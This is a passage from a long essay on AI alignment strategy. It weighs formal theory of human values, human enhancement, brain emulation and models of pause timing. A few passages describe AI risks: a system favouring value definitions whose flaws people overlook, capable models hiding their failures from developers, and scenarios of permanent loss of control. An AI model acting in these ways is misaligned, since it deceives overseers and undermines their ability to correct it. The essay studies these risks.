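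AI systems still fail to answer most of the research questions they try. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions and had published 730 manuscripts in 375 groups by late November. If each group answers one question, the success rate is about 9%. That is extraordinary for open research problems, particularly at an average of about three hours of computing per published result, but a theorist who needs the answer to one particular question can't count on getting it.

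### Questions nobody has posed

All of these problems had precise statements before any AI system worked on them. The Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had checked the wording. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. The file that states the matrix result is short and readable, as Maier found. It lists the permitted operations, counts each as one unit, and defines the exponent.

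A similar file for Ann's values would have to define what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a formal definition of a reasonable account of someone's values "would likely already solve the problem", since a computer could then search for the account that fits it best. Stating the problem may therefore be most of the work of solving it, whereas the Riemann hypothesis was stated in 1859 and is still unproven 167 years later.

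Translating an idea into a formal statement is risky even in mathematics. OpenAI announced a result on the equations of fluid flow with both a written proof and a Lean proof. According to Torres's description of a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, the two proofs don't correspond, so the successful check in Lean is no evidence that the written proof is correct. Mathematicians have studied those equations for two centuries. A mismatch between a formal definition of welfare and what people mean by the word would be much harder to notice.

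If nobody could read a proof about values, as with the proof about the primes, that would be less of a problem as long as people understood and accepted its definitions and assumptions.

Some of the theory is already precise enough for AI systems to work on. Given a list of ways in which people might err, a set of experiments, and a set of decisions that a system will face, they can try to prove whether the values still possible after the experiments would always recommend the same decisions. This is an ordinary mathematical question for any particular list, and provers like those of this autumn could probably answer many such questions quickly. The result would be a catalogue of what a value learner could find out under each set of assumptions, though someone would still have to determine which assumptions describe human beings.

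More optimistic people think AI systems will soon pose questions as well as answer them. Claude did more than fill in steps for Alpöge, and it found the idea behind the new algorithms itself. MoveTheNeedle.news suggests that the greatest change may come in choosing what to investigate. Mathematicians have also made a vague idea exact before. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others gave different definitions of what it means to compute something. These turned out to be equivalent, which helped persuade mathematicians that the definitions had captured the idea. An AI system could look for similar agreement among its draft definitions of a person's values, and discard those that give ridiculous answers.

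Philosophers have produced perhaps a few dozen serious accounts of welfare and rarely work out their consequences in detail, so a system that did this overnight could eliminate many of the accounts. But the definition of computation is a weaker precedent than it looks. Everyone agreed in 1930 that adding two numbers was a computation, so a definition that excluded it would have failed, whereas people disagree about the test cases for values. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a famous puzzle about gambling and got different answers about which choice was rational. Some people changed their minds when Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers.

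Someone must also choose among the remaining draft definitions of values and agency. If an AI system keeps the definitions that people approve of, it has an incentive to favor ones whose flaws people overlook. If it uses its own judgement, its choice rests on normative assumptions from its training that nobody chose deliberately. People could still use the system to find objections and make the choice themselves, but they would be limited by how well they can reason about those objections.

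The optimists could still be right, and their view can be tested. An AI system would propose a definition, and people from different moral traditions would look for flaws in it before learning which of their own opinions it supported. If most of them still accepted the definition afterwards, the AI system would have posed the question about as well as anyone could.

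## Judging human enhancement and brain emulation as sources of abler researchers

However good the other tools become, people will still have to judge whether a definition of human values is right, and they may not be capable enough to do it well. In a footnote to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that Yudkowsky and Soares both thought humanity "should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability". They wanted people to pursue enhancement first, for example by uploading (whole-brain emulation), and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI varied in how hopeful they were about this.

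### The case for abler people

Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't consider alignment unsolvable, but they think today's researchers are so far from solving it that a researcher's confidence in a solution is poor evidence that it works. They compare these researchers to the alchemists who kept believing they had learned to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do this, as nuclear physicists do, should feel different from merely believing that you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference.

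Yudkowsky and Soares think a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so its builders, unlike alchemists, could not learn from their mistake. They also reject having AI systems solve alignment. They argue that an AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would already be dangerous, and that researchers who can't check its answers can't train it to give good ones.

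Humans come "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest people share everyone else's basic social motives. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might learn to notice when they were rationalising, until the ideas they expected to work did work. They would still make mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident. The plan therefore depends on better judgement at least as much as on greater problem-solving ability.

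Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the human enhancement plan would work, and they want people to explore other approaches too. The plan would take many enhanced researchers and years or decades of work, so they want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the safety gained by waiting against the people who die in the meantime, and he describes the delay Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind as presumably very long.

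More capable people might also help without solving alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, another page of the supplement, suggests that they could design better treaties and institutions. They might also speed up medicine and other sciences enough that people would have less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues more generally that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably reduce the risk of extinction, because making people less intelligent would not reduce it, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the safest. This form of argument is called the reversal test, and Bostrom helped to devise it to expose bias towards the status quo.

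The first premise is doubtful here. A less intelligent humanity might have taken centuries longer to invent AI, or never invented it. Greater intelligence might help alignment researchers make AI safer, but it also helps chip designers bring dangerous AI closer. The argument works better for a few hundred people doing safety research during an enforced halt than for humanity as a whole.

Some critics see little difference between this plan and the AI companies' plan to have AI systems do alignment research, since both hand the problem to something smarter. Developers can also study an AI system in ways that nobody would accept for a person, such as copying it, reading its internals and testing it thousands of times. The usual reply is that enhancement adds ability to people whose values are already acceptable, while AI developers have to instill such values in a system that is already capable.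 This reply is good for a small enhancement but weakens as the change to the person gets larger, because there is less reason to assume that her values will survive it.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only proposed method that companies already sell. In fertility treatment, a clinic usually creates several embryos and transfers one. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people. Parents who want a more intelligent child can then pick the embryo with the highest score.

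The expected gain, compared with picking at random, is

gain = *e*(*n*) × *s*.

Here *e*(*n*) is how far the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations, and *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains a fraction *R*² of the variance in IQ across the population, its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*². Siblings differ less because they inherit their genes from the same two parents. They have about half the population's genetic variance, which gives

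*s* = 15 × √(*R*²/2).

Suppose parents have 10 embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance in IQ. The top-scoring embryo is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above the average embryo, which is *e*(10), and one standard deviation in predicted IQ among siblings, *s*, is 3.35 points. The expected gain is therefore about 5 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical account of the industry, uses the same two inputs, the genetic variation among siblings and the accuracy of the score within a family.

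A genetic score can be much less accurate within a family than across the population. Parents who carry variants associated with high test scores may also read more to their children, and a score calculated across families includes the effect of the reading as if it were genetic. Siblings have the same parents, so comparing them removes most of this error.

The developers of one commercial score tested it on siblings and found an association of about 0.45 with general ability, after correcting for errors in short intelligence tests. If this means that ability rises by 0.45 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score, the *R*² is about 20%, and the expected gain from choosing among 10 embryos is about 7 IQ points. The developers found an effect about a third smaller in African Americans, for whom the gain would be closer to 5 points. The score's exact weights are proprietary,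 which makes it harder for outsiders to check, though the developers report similar findings for a score built from public data.

| Embryos | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 12 points | 15 points |

The 33% column comes from *Embryo selection*, an analysis of the state of the art in 2016 and 2017. It assumed that common genetic variants could explain 33% of the variance in intelligence, as measured by the tests then in use, and calculated a maximum gain of 9 points from 10 embryos. The best polygenic score of 2016 would have given about 3 points. Scores have improved a lot in the ten years since, and may already provide most of the gain possible with 10 embryos. Choosing from 100 embryos would add only about 5 more points, and few couples could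 produce that many.

Companies can make the gain sound larger by describing it differently. In November 2026 Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported that Nucleus projected a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and lowest predictions, the best embryo is only about 7 points above the average one, which is close to the estimate from the sibling data. This gain is also an average over many families. Other factors besides these variants affect intelligence, so an individual child may well turn out less able than the sibling the parents would otherwise have had.

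A gain of 7 IQ points is modest for one child, but if a whole population gained 7 points and its spread stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 1.3 to 5.7 in 1,000. A large programme could therefore produce more researchers of a kind that already exists, but it would do very little to produce someone one or two steps beyond Einstein.

Embryo selection would also be slow. A child conceived in 2027 from a selected embryo is unlikely to begin serious research before about 2050, and she might choose another career. Larger gains would need several rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, which Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed in 2014, laboratories would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. This would avoid waiting twenty years for each generation to grow up, but the final children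 would still have to grow up before they could do research.

Scientists disagree about whether companies should sell such tests. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, contrasts them with established tests that reliably detect conditions such as Down's syndrome, and reports that professional organisations have called the claims of embryo selection companies premature and reckless. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reports that Nucleus offers predictions of intelligence alongside height, eye colour and about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, objects that such screening presses parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A programme to breed alignment researchers would raise this concern in an extreme form because it would create children to do a particular job.

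### Gene editing and brain-computer interfaces

Gene editing could in principle change more than embryo selection, which can only choose among the gene combinations the parents produce. Editing an embryo is a form of germline editing, so the person's descendants would also inherit the changes. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and many countries ban starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

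He targeted a single gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If, for illustration, each edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 20 points would need 100 edits. If each edit also had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, the embryo would escape serious damage only about 37% of the time. Editing also requires more knowledge than selection. The score used for selection can rely on a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does, whereas editing that variant would achieve nothing.

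Even Jonathan Anomaly, of the embryo selection company Herasight, says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Editing could widen that gap, and mistakes would pass to grandchildren who had no say.

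An enhanced adult could start work much sooner and could agree to the procedure, but the evidence for adult enhancement is much weaker. The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* includes an analysis arguing that editing genes in adults' brains might make them significantly more intelligent, and an article it describes as speculations about brain-computer interfaces. The list includes no experiment in which either method made a healthy person better at research. Gene editing would have to reach a large share of the brain's billions of cells, and many of the relevant genes may act mainly while the brain is growing.

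Brain-computer interfaces already let some paralysed people type and move a cursor. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is a long way from making anyone cleverer. Screens send information into the brain very efficiently through the eyes. An interface that taught someone physics would have to connect with her existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how the brain stores those. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that AI researchers could use a partial understanding of how it does before biologists did.

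*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses a possible general reason why enhancement is hard. "Algernon's law" holds that if evolution could have made a change to the brain but didn't, the change probably brings no net advantage in survival and reproduction. An easy improvement in intelligence should therefore have a hidden drawback. But evolution selected for reproductive success, and it worked under limits that people can escape, for instance by selecting more strongly than nature ever did. The sibling data are somewhat reassuring, because the developers of the commercial score found that siblings with higher scores also had less heart and metabolic disease, and they found no large harmful side effects. These findings cover only variation within the normal range, and nobody has data on people well outside it.

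### What a brain emulation requires

Emulation could avoid the wait for children to grow up, and an emulated researcher could be copied and perhaps run faster than a living one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of those outputs, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her well, but if asked about a childhood holiday that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of her brain would either recall the holiday or report that it had no memory of one.

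To emulate a brain, researchers record the activity of its neurons while the animal is alive. After death they preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The researchers then write an equation for each neuron, adjust the equations until their output matches the recordings, and run the whole system on a computer, ideally connected to a simulated body.

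The largest complete brain map so far covers a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. Google Research, which made the map with the Janelia research campus and others, announced it in September 2026 in *A connectomics milestone*. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many.

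Within days, people were posting videos in which the fly appeared to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the videos with published code and found that most didn't show a working path from the fly's senses to its movements. The fly in the title had been overtrained on one piece of music and barely used what it saw. Mineault states that nobody has uploaded a fly.

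A connectome shows how many connections run from one neuron to another but, as Mineault explains, not how strong or fast each connection is or how individual neurons respond. In a 2024 model of the fly's brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and fitted a single number to scale all the connections. When they stimulated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, its feeding neurons became active, as they would in a real fly. That is impressive for such a crude model, but Mineault notes that a fly's behaviour depends heavily on fixed wiring, while much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning, so success with flies may not carry over to people.

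The best-known fly model also can't learn or form memories, because nothing in it changes with experience. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how the company Eon Systems connected the model's 139,255 simulated neurons to a virtual body, which walked and groomed itself. A researcher with the same limitation would be useless after a few minutes because they couldn't remember their own work.

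Researchers have run much larger models, but with less accurate wiring. The largest described in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* is a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. The team estimated the connections from a medical scan far too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has. Dueweke (2025) reports on a more detailed simulation of a mouse's whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

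### What remains to be done

Brain emulation is held back more by a lack of neural recordings than by computing power. Schons, who led the 2025 report, points out that computers of the 1980s could have run simple models of a worm's 300 or so neurons. Scientists mapped those neurons in 1986 but still can't emulate the worm accurately, because they lack the recordings needed to set the equations. The best recording captured about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes. A crawling worm swings its head too fast for the microscopes to follow.

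The gap is far larger for people. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second, while the best optical methods record about 20 million a second, from a small part of a mouse's brain. Schons expects researchers to work around this limit by learning to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, which they can examine in a dead brain. He calls the idea speculative and surprisingly neglected.

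Mapping looks more tractable because its costs have fallen. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent small-animal projects have cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so Schons thinks the cost must fall to about a cent per neuron. New software has cut the human work of correcting traced neurons by a factor of about 80, and a method that expands brain tissue lets researchers use cheaper light microscopes.

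The hardest part of brain emulation may be reproducing how the brain learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within a second, but not the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days. Imaging tissue in enough detail currently destroys it, so nobody can watch the same connection change over a week. Laboratories could grow neurons in dishes and measure them at different times. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5 to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

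Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to brain emulation. Schons thinks that, with enough money, researchers could emulate a brain of under a million neurons within three to eight years. If they succeed, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He puts error bars of 20 to 50 years on the human date, so it could be close to 2100. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation?* also puts human brain simulation a few decades away.

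*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulation will almost certainly arrive after AGI, which its author expects within twenty years and probably within five to ten. If the race towards AGI continues, this order of arrival is a strong reason not to rely on emulation. It matters much less to people who want governments to halt the race first. Their plan depends on whether a halt could last until the 2050s or later.

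AI might shorten the wait, and an AI confined to the physical sciences could perhaps do some of the work. Schons doubts that the gains would multiply, since the process has dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve handling brain tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even with superintelligent help, the work would take a minimum of about six months, and more likely over a year, because researchers would still have to prepare tissue and test the method on mice. Their first attempt on a human might also reveal, after they had destroyed the brain, that they had failed to record something important.

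The same analysis estimates that one of the first emulations, running at normal speed, would need between 10,000 and 40,000 GPUs of the kind used to train AI, mainly to hold its connections in memory. At the middle of that range, 1% of the world's forecast supply of such chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulated people. A halt on AI would free many more chips, but whoever guarded them would have to make sure that nobody used them to train AI.

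### Motives and judgement

Enhanced people would help only if they used their ability well. According to MIRI's 2024 update, Yudkowsky helped found the organisation in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He later decided he had been completely wrong. The plan for enhancement avoids this mistake because it relies on motives that people already have. Yudkowsky and Soares expect modestly enhanced people to keep roughly the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else.

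They admit that this isn't enough. They call it "entirely reasonable" to worry that a group with the power to create superintelligence could be tempted to seize control. They think the problem is manageable if the group's members start out visibly altruistic, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in an institution with well-designed incentives.

Adult enhancement would fit these conditions best, because a committee could choose people with long records of kindness and watch for changes. It also has the least evidence behind it of any of the methods. Nobody can observe an embryo's character, and choosing embryos by an intelligence score doesn't select for altruism. An institution could still wait until the children had grown up and hire only those who seemed trustworthy, much as employers do now. That would reduce the supply of researchers, and clever people with bad intentions may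 be good at seeming trustworthy.

Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers whose good character is already visible, but Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains. Such an emulation wouldn't be a copy of any one person, so it would have no past behaviour to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss this problem. Copying a specific person with her memories and personality intact is a further and more speculative step.

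Even an emulation of a specific person could differ from the original. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* supports this with evidence from drugs and genetics. Antidepressants change how people process emotion, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair memory, and a small variation in a single enzyme affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore be recognisably similar to the original person but have altered emotions and personality, as if that person had taken a drug for years.

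Running an emulated researcher faster makes gradual changes in her character harder to catch. Suppose errors in the learning rules take a year of experience to change her character. At 100 times normal speed, she would live through that year in less than four days, and almost two years would pass for her between weekly meetings with colleagues. Developers could limit the change by restoring her from a saved copy every evening, but she would forget each day's research, and many people would consider this cruel.

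Speed also gives an emulation power over people who think more slowly. Even a kind person might do terrible harm by accident if they acted for the equivalent of thousands of years with superhuman abilities. Some supporters would emulate many different people and enhance them all gradually, so that none gets far ahead and they can check one another. A hundred copies of one person would be much worse at this, because they would tend to overlook the same things. Even with different people, the arrangement protects everyone else only if the group as a whole stays trustworthy. An emulation is also the most complete model of a human anyone could build, and it would understand its overseers at least as well as a value learner would, which is the kind of system postponement is meant to avoid.

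Good motives don't guarantee good judgement, either. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that some of the ablest people alive are working at companies that will kill everyone. They could reply that enhanced people would be well beyond that level of ability. But intelligence clearly doesn't prevent the kind of error they fear within the range observed so far, and it's a guess that it would do so just beyond that range.

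Ordinary people would also have to decide whether to accept the results. The enhanced researchers' account of what humanity values would include judgements about which human choices are mistakes, and enhancement would not make those judgements easier to derive from people's behaviour. Everyone else would have to follow the reasoning or take it on trust. If the enhancement were modest, the rest of humanity could probably still follow most of the argument.

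Almost nobody will be able to take the acceptance test for enhancement before 2050. The test will also become harder to pass as AI systems improve, because the unenhanced researchers in the comparison group will have them too. A gain of 7 IQ points may be undetectable when both groups have the help of a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares want is easier to measure. Researchers could work on hard problems whose answers later become clear, record which of their ideas they are confident will work, and count how often they are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such predictions fail, a researcher would need to make about 300 without a failure. At three months per problem, that would take 75 years, so testers would have to pool a team's records or use shorter problems. They could start with today's researchers, because anyone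 who did unusually well would be worth having on AI alignment now, whatever their IQ.

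## Estimating whether waiting will produce the tools

None of the four tools passes its acceptance test yet, so the case for postponing value learning depends on how likely they are to pass while people wait. Nobody can estimate this from past data, because nobody has waited for these tools before. But simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter most, and a few past pauses in scientific research give a rough idea of when waiting has helped.

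### Four tools at 5% a year

Suppose, for illustration, that each tool has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that a particular tool hasn't arrived after ten years is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that it has. If the four tools arrive independently, the chance of getting at least one within ten years is 1 − 0.6^4, or 87%, and the chance of getting all four is 0.4^4, or 2.6%.

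| Length of wait | One particular tool | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 14% | 46% | 0.04% |
| 10 years | 40% | 87% | 2.6% |
| 20 years | 64% | 98% | 17% |
| 40 years | 87% | over 99% | 58% |

There is good reason to wait ten years if any one of the tools would be enough, but if all four are needed, it would take about 36 years to have an even chance of getting them. Ambitious value learning seems closer to needing all four, because each tool removes a different difficulty. Human enhancement is a partial exception, since more capable researchers would mainly help build the other three. Even if it isn't needed, the chance of getting the other three within ten years is only about 6.5%.

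Some tools also depend on others. Formal verification is of little use for human values until theorists have specified them. If researchers can start on one tool only after another has arrived, the chance of having both within ten years is about 9%, compared with 16% if they can work on both from the start.

Assuming independence, by contrast, may make the estimate too low, because a single development might bring several tools at once. The obvious candidate is AI that does most kinds of research well. In the extreme case, the four tools arrive together or not at all, and the chance of having all of them after ten years is 40% instead of 2.6%. Much of the disagreement about waiting is about whether people can count on such a development.

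The 5% should also fall with each year that passes without a result. Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that a tool is possible and, if it is, a 10% chance that it arrives in any given year. Their estimate for the first year is 5%. After ten years without a result, the chance that the tool is possible drops to 26%, and the estimate for the next year drops to 2.6%. After twenty years, the estimate for the next year is 1.1%.

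People who are sure the tool is possible, but unsure how hard it is, should lower their estimate more slowly. If they trust the 5% about as much as they would trust a record of one arrival in twenty years, their estimate after *n* years without a result is

1/(20 + *n*),

which gives 3.3% after ten years and 2.5% after twenty.

In these formulas, a year counts as evidence only if people spent it trying. Few people have worked on theory or brain emulation, so the lack of success so far is weak evidence that either is impossible. A year of partial progress should also lower the estimated chance of success less than a year with no progress.

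The formulas also assume that research continues in much the same way. At the end of 2025 the Riemann hypothesis had gone 166 years without a proof, so the second formula would have put the chance of a proof in 2026 at about 0.5%. Mathematicians proved it that November, after they had begun to get help from AI. Estimates of when a tool will arrive should therefore give less weight to the years before AI systems could do research. By the same reasoning, five years of failure by very capable AI systems would lower the estimated chance of success much more than fifty years of failure by a few philosophers.

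### Serial time and capable models

Some research needs serial time, because each step has to wait for the one before it. Suppose a programme would take today's researchers 20 years, including 5 years of steps that must follow one another. Ten times as many researchers would finish in 5 + 15/10 = 6.5 years, and the work would take at least 5 years however many researchers there were. Other research needs capable models to experiment on, and if everyone has stopped building AI, waiting won't provide better ones.

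Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez made an early case for delaying AGI. They wanted 40% to 60% of alignment researchers to work on that instead of on alignment itself. A year's delay gives every researcher an extra year, including the few best, who they thought might be more than 50 times as valuable as a typical researcher.

But even they thought that a year gained just before AGI would be worth more than a year gained earlier. By then there would be more researchers, who would know more about the problem and the kind of system they had to align. These researchers might also have AI assistants that made a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. Slowing AI down now would add serial time without those assistants.

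Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, used history to argue against pausing. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study, so they mostly worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading false ideas, such as that AI systems would be rigid maximisers. Belrose argued that a pause would bring another "winter", in which plausible mistakes would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

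This is a good argument about interpretability. Without a real model to test, researchers might still believe that sparse autoencoders work better than simple probes on unfamiliar requests. The argument is weaker for theory. The proof that behaviour alone can't reveal someone's values dates from 2017, in the middle of the supposed winter, and required no AI system. The field was also tiny before 2020, so its slow progress may have been due as much to a lack of people as to a lack of models.

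Belrose's argument has also weakened over time. A pause stops people from building stronger models but leaves them the ones they have. In 2023 that meant GPT-4, but today it would include systems that can prove famous theorems and that sometimes behave badly in ways worth studying. These systems may still differ from the ones people eventually need to align, but researchers could run plenty of experiments on them.

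In 2026 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argued for restraint while agreeing with much of the case for capable models. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so if the problem is hard, relying on them would require a very long pause. He would prefer to have AI systems do most of the research, so a pause would have to leave researchers with access to strong models and enough computing power to run them. He imagines restraint in stages, with a decision at each new level of capability about whether to go on, instead of one long halt until somebody solves the problem.

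Carlsmith also doubts that a pause could last for decades. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power would catch up with the paused leaders in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, but they are much harder to monitor than data centres. He thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, and he expects those years to be the most valuable for research. But if a particular tool has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a three-year wait has only a 14% chance of producing it.

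Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project forecasts AI development, gave a longer estimate in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks a few months are probably not enough to solve alignment, because a capable system can hide its failures until it is too late to correct them. In his view, developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and may have to redo some of the training. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. But a very large number of aligned AIs, each as able as a human expert and thinking 100 times as fast, might finish the research in a few years.

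Faster researchers can shorten serial work, but additional researchers can't, so Kokotajlo's plan might get around the five-year minimum in the example above. But it works only for steps that consist of thinking, not for growing tissue or raising children. His estimate also assumes that the AI researchers are aligned and aren't deceiving anyone, and one of the main reasons people want interpretability is to check that. So the few years he estimates might begin only after the first tool had arrived, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone could safely get that far.

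The four tools therefore depend on different things happening during the wait. Interpretability researchers need strong models to examine. Theory needs good ideas and perhaps AI provers, but hardly any experiments on dangerous systems. Formal verification already has provers but depends on progress in theory. Enhancement and emulation mostly need years of laboratory work, which could continue even if all AI development stopped. Such a halt might be ideal for emulation but could be quite bad for interpretability.

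### A 12-month pause in Gan's model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models much of this disagreement with two numbers: how much more productive safety research becomes as AI gets stronger, and how much early safety research still helps with later systems. People who want to wait for capable models expect research to become much more productive, while those who want to start early expect most of what they learn to remain useful.

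The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Gan takes the main figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The danger at any moment is

danger per month = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*).

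Here *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, and *k* is the danger of each step towards a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the danger. A pause removes the danger from new steps, but the danger of running the current model remains.

At the usual level of effort, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. During a pause, the developer can move the computing power it was using to make AI stronger into safety research, which goes about 2.16 times as fast as a result. A 12-month pause cuts all later danger to about 11% of what it would have been. If the pause comes at the beginning, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

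Gan then varies the two numbers and finds the best month to begin the pause.

| Research productivity by the end of the period | Knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

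A long delay before the pause is best only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, waiting until month 9.2 reduces the risk by only about 3 percentage points, while losing half the knowledge raises it by between 12 and 16 points. In this model, whether the knowledge stays useful therefore matters more than exactly when the pause begins.

Researchers partly control whether the work they do while waiting will apply to later systems. A theorem about which values the evidence can reveal holds for every future system, while a probe fitted to one model's activations is useless on the next, though the method of fitting it may carry over. People who start waiting early should therefore put more of their effort into theory and general methods, and leave much of the detailed work on particular models until later.

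Waiting until very late to pause is dangerous in Gan's model. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. After month 15.9, an extra month of research at the usual level of effort does more harm than good, because the existing AI model is already so dangerous to run and so little of the danger is still to come. This is a warning against planning to use the strongest possible models for research and pause only at the last moment.

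The model also shows when a pause of a given length would be too short. Suppose a government promises to keep the danger below about 5% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year. The final system's danger must then fall by a factor of about 57, which takes nearly six halvings. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. Developers have 30 months, but they also need some of their computing power to build the system. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, nobody can keep both promises, however the work is scheduled.

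The answer therefore depends on a research productivity figure that, as Gan points out, nobody has measured. The 8.3% comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a careful regulatory regime could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan models that regime as a one-year pause and calculates how productive research would have to be to achieve the reduction.

The model also assumes that every month of research makes future systems a little safer. That may be true of imperfect checks, where each new one catches a few more faults. It is much less plausible for a theory of human values, which might be useless for twenty years and then suddenly work. For that kind of tool, the chance that it arrives during the pause is a better guide, and by that measure a 12-month pause looks considerably less promising.

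### Bostrom's model and the price of waiting

Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait before superintelligence is launched, if they care only about their own life expectancy. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and let people live for 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 more years without it. Launching it might kill everyone, but anyone who dies during the wait misses the cure. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

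Suppose a launch today would kill everyone with probability *p*, and safety research reduces this risk at a steady rate *r*. If people die at rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, the best time to wait is

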